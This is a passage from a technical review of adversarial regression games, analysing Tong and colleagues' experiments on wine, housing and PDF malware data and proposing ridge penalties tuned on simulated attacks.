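The paper presents the errors in bar charts and heat maps, and its conclusions from them are mainly qualitative. On the red wine data, the equilibrium model was significantly more robust than the three alternatives. The Boston results also favoured it. On the PDF data, it did worse than lasso when β was zero, which the paper describes as expected because such data contain no attack.

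If the learners know that β is zero, the penalty constant c is zero too, and the equilibrium model is ordinary least squares. This exception therefore means that lasso predicted clean PDF scores better than least squares did. It doesn't show that defending against attacks reduces accuracy on clean data, because the equilibrium model included no defence here.

### Results with wrong estimates

Real learners have to estimate the attack parameters, for example from past attacks. In the second set of experiments, Tong and colleagues fixed the learners' estimates and varied the actual β and λ. These are the estimates they used:

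| Data set | Assumed β | Assumed λ | Assumed β/λ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Red wine, second setting | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Boston housing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Boston housing, second setting | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

The last column matters most because the equilibrium model depends on β and λ only through the ratio shown there. On the Boston data, the setting with the smaller assumed β prepares the model for the greater threat because its assumed λ is so small.

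The learners' estimates of the attacker's target are also wrong. In the published version of the paper, they assume that the attacker wants to raise each wine's score by a random amount t, which lies between 0 and 4.05 when they underestimate the target and between 4.05 and 10 when they overestimate it. For malicious PDF files, they assume that the attacker wants a reduction of between 2.66 and 5.32 points in one case and between 5.32 and 7.98 in the other.

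The preprint gives a different formula, in which t is the target itself instead of its difference from the true score, and this has the opposite effect. The penalty uses only the squared distance between target and true score, which is actually at most 16.4 per wine. With the published formula, this squared distance averages 5.5 for the underestimate and 52.3 for the overestimate. With the preprint's formula, the averages would be 15.1 and 5.5, so learners who "overestimated" the target would use the smaller penalty. The preprint's formula is probably an error, so anyone repeating the experiment should use the published one.

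On red wine, the equilibrium model was consistently more robust than the alternatives despite the wrong estimates. On the Boston data, it was at least as robust as the others except when β was zero, meaning there was no attack. Defending worsened its performance in that case because the learners had shrunk their coefficients, assuming that the attacker would alter 30 per cent of the files.

The model tolerates fairly large errors in the estimates. With one feature, a tenfold error in c changes the equilibrium coefficient by less than a factor of 2.2, roughly the cube root of 10. Errors in different parameters can also cancel. A learner who assumes λ = 0.5 when the actual value is 1 makes c four times too large, which more than makes up for underestimating the squared target distance by a factor of three.

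### Ridge and lasso behind least squares

When β was large, ridge and lasso were less robust on the Boston data than least squares, which has no penalty. Tong and colleagues called this surprising. They explain that a penalty protects a model only against disturbances up to a certain size, and they suggest that a penalised model's performance can get worse quickly if the actual disturbance is larger.

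This explains why the protection might be too weak, but not why it would be worse than none. Take the robust form of ridge with a budget ρ, and compare its model θ₁ with the least-squares model θ₀. Write r₁ and r₀ for their residuals on the training data. Since θ₁ is the best model for the budget ρ,

‖r₁‖ + ρ‖θ₁‖ ≤ ‖r₀‖ + ρ‖θ₀‖.

Least squares has the smallest possible residual, so θ₁ can't be longer than θ₀. If the adversary's actual budget ρ' is larger than ρ, we can add (ρ' − ρ)‖θ₁‖ to the left side of the inequality and (ρ' − ρ)‖θ₀‖ to the right, and it still holds. Ridge's worst-case training error is therefore no higher than that of least squares, even when the penalty is far too small. The same argument works for lasso with its own norm and budgets.

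The reversal must come from something this worst-case argument leaves out. For lasso, the reason may be that its penalty limits the sum of the absolute coefficients, whereas the attacker's control depends on their Euclidean length. Suppose XᵀX has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and 1.8 off it, and least squares gives the coefficients (0.2, 1). A lasso weight of about 0.14 changes them to (0, 1.07), which lowers their sum from 1.2 to 1.07 but raises their Euclidean length from 1.02 to 1.07. With five learners and λ = 4, the attacker's weight w in the predictions rises slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59.

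Ridge can't have this problem, because a larger ridge penalty always shortens the coefficient vector. Its poor result may be due to differences between the training and test halves, which have only 253 houses each, or to how the software handled the constant term and the units of the features. Tong and colleagues don't describe any rescaling, although both the ridge penalty and the attacker's cost depend on the units. The cause will remain unclear unless someone repeats the experiment.

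### A comparison of penalties

The equilibrium model is itself a ridge model if the limits on the coefficients don't bind. The experiments therefore compare a ridge penalty calculated from the threat in the game with one chosen by cross-validation on unattacked files.

In the first set of experiments, the equilibrium model has a large advantage because it receives exact information about the attack that will follow, while ordinary ridge receives none. The results are good evidence that such information helps, but they don't show that the approximate game is the best way to use it. With the same information, a learner could try many ridge penalties, simulate the attack on each model, and keep the penalty with the lowest loss. Tong and colleagues did not test this method, which can't do worse than the equilibrium model on the tuning data as long as the equilibrium penalty is among the candidates.

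In the running example, we can compare all these methods. All five learners use the same model, and the last two columns give the cost for each learner:

| How the learners choose the penalty | Penalty μ | Coefficient | Threat A (β = 1, λ = 4) | Threat B (β = 0.25, λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (least squares) | 0 | 1.60 | 4.51 | 1.62 |
| Cross-validation on clean files | 0.3 | 1.51 | 4.04 | 1.57 |
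| Equilibrium of the approximate game | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.15 |
| Tuning on simulated threat A | 5.7 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 3.05 |
| Tuning on simulated threat B | 0.5 | 1.46 | 3.73 | 1.56 |

Under threat A, the equilibrium model is much better than ridge with cross-validation, as in the published experiments. Under threat B, ridge with cross-validation is better. Cross-validation happens to choose a nearly ideal penalty, while the equilibrium model does worse than a model with no penalty, even though the learners know the attack parameters exactly. The approximate game gives the same penalty for both threats, but the best penalties differ by more than a factor of ten.

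The plain average does surprisingly well here too. If the learners score both files at 2.5, each has a cost of 0.5 under either threat. Only the model tuned to threat A has a lower cost, and only when threat A is the actual threat. Two files are far too few to justify ignoring the features in general, but when attacks are frequent, a learner should check whether its model beats the average.

The experiments also favour the equilibrium model because the simulated attacker follows that model's assumptions. The attacker minimises the same squared costs, sees every coefficient, and can give the features any values. In the PDF experiment, it chooses values for principal components, which are weighted combinations of features, and there may be no working file with those values. The errors therefore measure robustness to a mathematical attack, and an attack with real malware could be weaker or take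 a different form.

The experiments also do not test the equilibrium itself. All the learners use the same method in each comparison, so the results concern shared models. A test for an equilibrium would let a single learner change its model and check whether its error falls.

### Does it pay to overestimate the attacker?

Tong and colleagues advise learners to overestimate the attacker's strength by assuming a small λ, a large β and an exaggerated target. Their robustness theorem is one reason for this advice, but the corrected version supports it only up to a point.

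They also find support for this advice in their heat maps. On the PDF data, the equilibrium model had lower errors where the learners had overestimated the attack than where they had underestimated it, with similar patterns on red wine. But the learners' estimates are the same in every cell of a map, and only the actual attack changes. The learners overestimate the attack in the cells where it is weaker or rarer, and almost any model does better there. In the running example with λ = 4, the cost of least squares, which makes no assumption about an attacker, falls from 4.51 to 1.28 when β falls from 1 to 0.25. A proper test of the advice would keep the attack fixed and change the estimate.

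The running example allows such a test. In the following table, the learners know β and the targets but may misjudge λ by a factor of two. They then use the equilibrium model for their estimate. The third column is threat A, the fourth is the same attack with targets two points too low instead of too high, and the last is threat B:

| Assumed attack cost | Coefficient | Threat A | Threat A, low targets | Threat B |
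|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the true value | 1.28 | 2.69 | 4.71 | 1.65 |
| The true value | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4.84 | 2.15 |
| Half the true value | 0.72 | 0.03 | 5.46 | 3.20 |

The model in the last row, which overestimates the attacker, does very well under threat A, where the attack corrects predictions that are too low. It does worst of the three models if the attacker wants lower scores.

Under threat B, overestimating the attack raises the cost by about half, from 2.15 to 3.20, and underestimating it lowers the cost to 1.65. The learners would do best to assume an attack cost of about 7 when the true value is 2. The approximate game's penalty is already too large for a rare attack, so overestimating the attack moves the model further from the best choice.

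The attack rate above which a model has a lower loss than least squares depends on the model as well as the attacker. If λ is 2, a shared coefficient of 1 has a lower loss only when the attacker alters more than about 35 per cent of the files. An email provider that expects one message in a hundred to be tampered with should therefore be wary of advice that works when all of them are.

### Other experiments

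Naveiro and Ríos Insua made a similar comparison for the one-learner game, using 4,898 white wines. The attacker is a rival brand that wants every wine to score 0. The learner trains on two thirds of the wines, and the attacker alters the remaining third. The baseline is ridge regression on eleven principal components, with the penalty chosen using ten repeated splits of clean data.

The experiment varied c_d, the weight that the attacker puts on reaching its target, which is equivalent to an attack cost of λ = 1/c_d in the notation used here. When c_d was close to zero, the attacker barely changed the wines and the two models had the same error. As c_d grew, the error of ridge regression rose, while that of the game's solution stayed almost constant.

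The choice of target may explain much of this success. When the target is 0 for every wine, the attack on a single learner only multiplies each prediction by the same factor:

X*θ = λXθ / (λ + ‖θ‖²).

A learner that expects this can compensate with larger coefficients, but only up to a limit, because the factor falls as the coefficients grow. The learner can restore the least-squares predictions exactly if λ is at least four times the squared length of the least-squares coefficients.

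Suppose one learner in the running example faces an attacker with λ = 16 and a target of 0 for both files. With the least-squares coefficient of 1.6, the attack raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.44. If the learner instead uses a coefficient of 2, it predicts 2 and 4 without the attack. The attack multiplies these predictions by 0.8, giving 1.6 and 3.2. These equal the least-squares predictions without an attack, so the loss is again 0.20.

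So the best defence here is to increase the coefficient, which no ridge penalty can do. The equilibrium model would also shrink it, because the approximate game depends only on the distance to the target, not its direction. But the larger coefficient works only if the attack happens. Without an attack, the loss would be 1.

Later experiments with a single learner also showed that anticipating the attack helps. In 2021, Wang and colleagues predicted the sale prices of 372 residential buildings from 107 features, while simulated sellers tried to make each prediction 20 or 40 units too high. Their exact solutions were much more accurate than ridge regression. Again, the sellers behaved as the learner's model assumed.

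These papers don't repeat the five-learner comparison, and no replication appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Wei and colleagues used the red wine data in 2026, but they were comparing solvers for the one-learner game.

### Tuning ridge on simulated attacks

A learner can use the attacker model without relying on the approximate game's penalty. The attack has a simple formula, so the learner can include it in ordinary cross-validation:

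1. List plausible attacks, each with values for β, λ, z and the number of learners n. Include targets in both directions unless there is good reason to rule one out, and include the case of no attack.
2. Give each attack a weight according to how likely it seems.
3. For every candidate penalty μ, fit ridge regression on all but one part of the training data.
4. Simulate each attack on the part left out, and calculate the cost there. Repeat this for every part.
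5. Choose the μ with the lowest weighted average cost, and compare the resulting model with least squares and with the plain average score.

If all learners use the same model, the prediction after an attack is the weighted average (1 − w)Xθ + wz, so the learner can calculate it without computing the altered inputs. With 100 penalties, 200 attacks and ten parts, the learner evaluates 200,000 such averages, which takes seconds on data the size of the wine set.

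To see the effect of the weights, suppose the five learners consider threats A and B equally likely and do not know whether the attacker wants higher or lower scores. We have only two files, so we measure the cost on the same ones used for fitting. The best penalty is about 2.3, which gives an average cost of 2.68. The equilibrium penalty of 3 does almost as well, at 2.71, and both are clearly better than least squares, at 3.15.

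If threat B is three times as likely as threat A, the best penalty falls to about 0.84, with an average cost of 2.28. The equilibrium penalty is still 3, and its cost of 2.64 is now higher than the 2.40 of least squares. Tuning the penalty therefore helps the learners more in this second case than in the first, where the formula would have done nearly as well.

A cautious learner may choose the penalty with the lowest worst-case loss across the listed attacks, rather than the lowest average loss. This removes the need to weight the attacks, but one extreme attack on the list can determine the penalty. In either case, the learner should test the chosen model on attacks that it did not use for tuning, such as attacks that change only some of the features, or those found in files that real attackers have altered.

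If the other learners won't adopt the same model, the learner has to guess their coefficients and use the general formula for the attacker's best response. For example, if the other four use least squares under threat B, the remaining learner does best with a penalty of about 1.25, which lowers its cost from 1.62 to 1.00. That penalty is more than twice the one that would be best for all five together, and it raises the cost of each of the others from 1.62 to 1.83.
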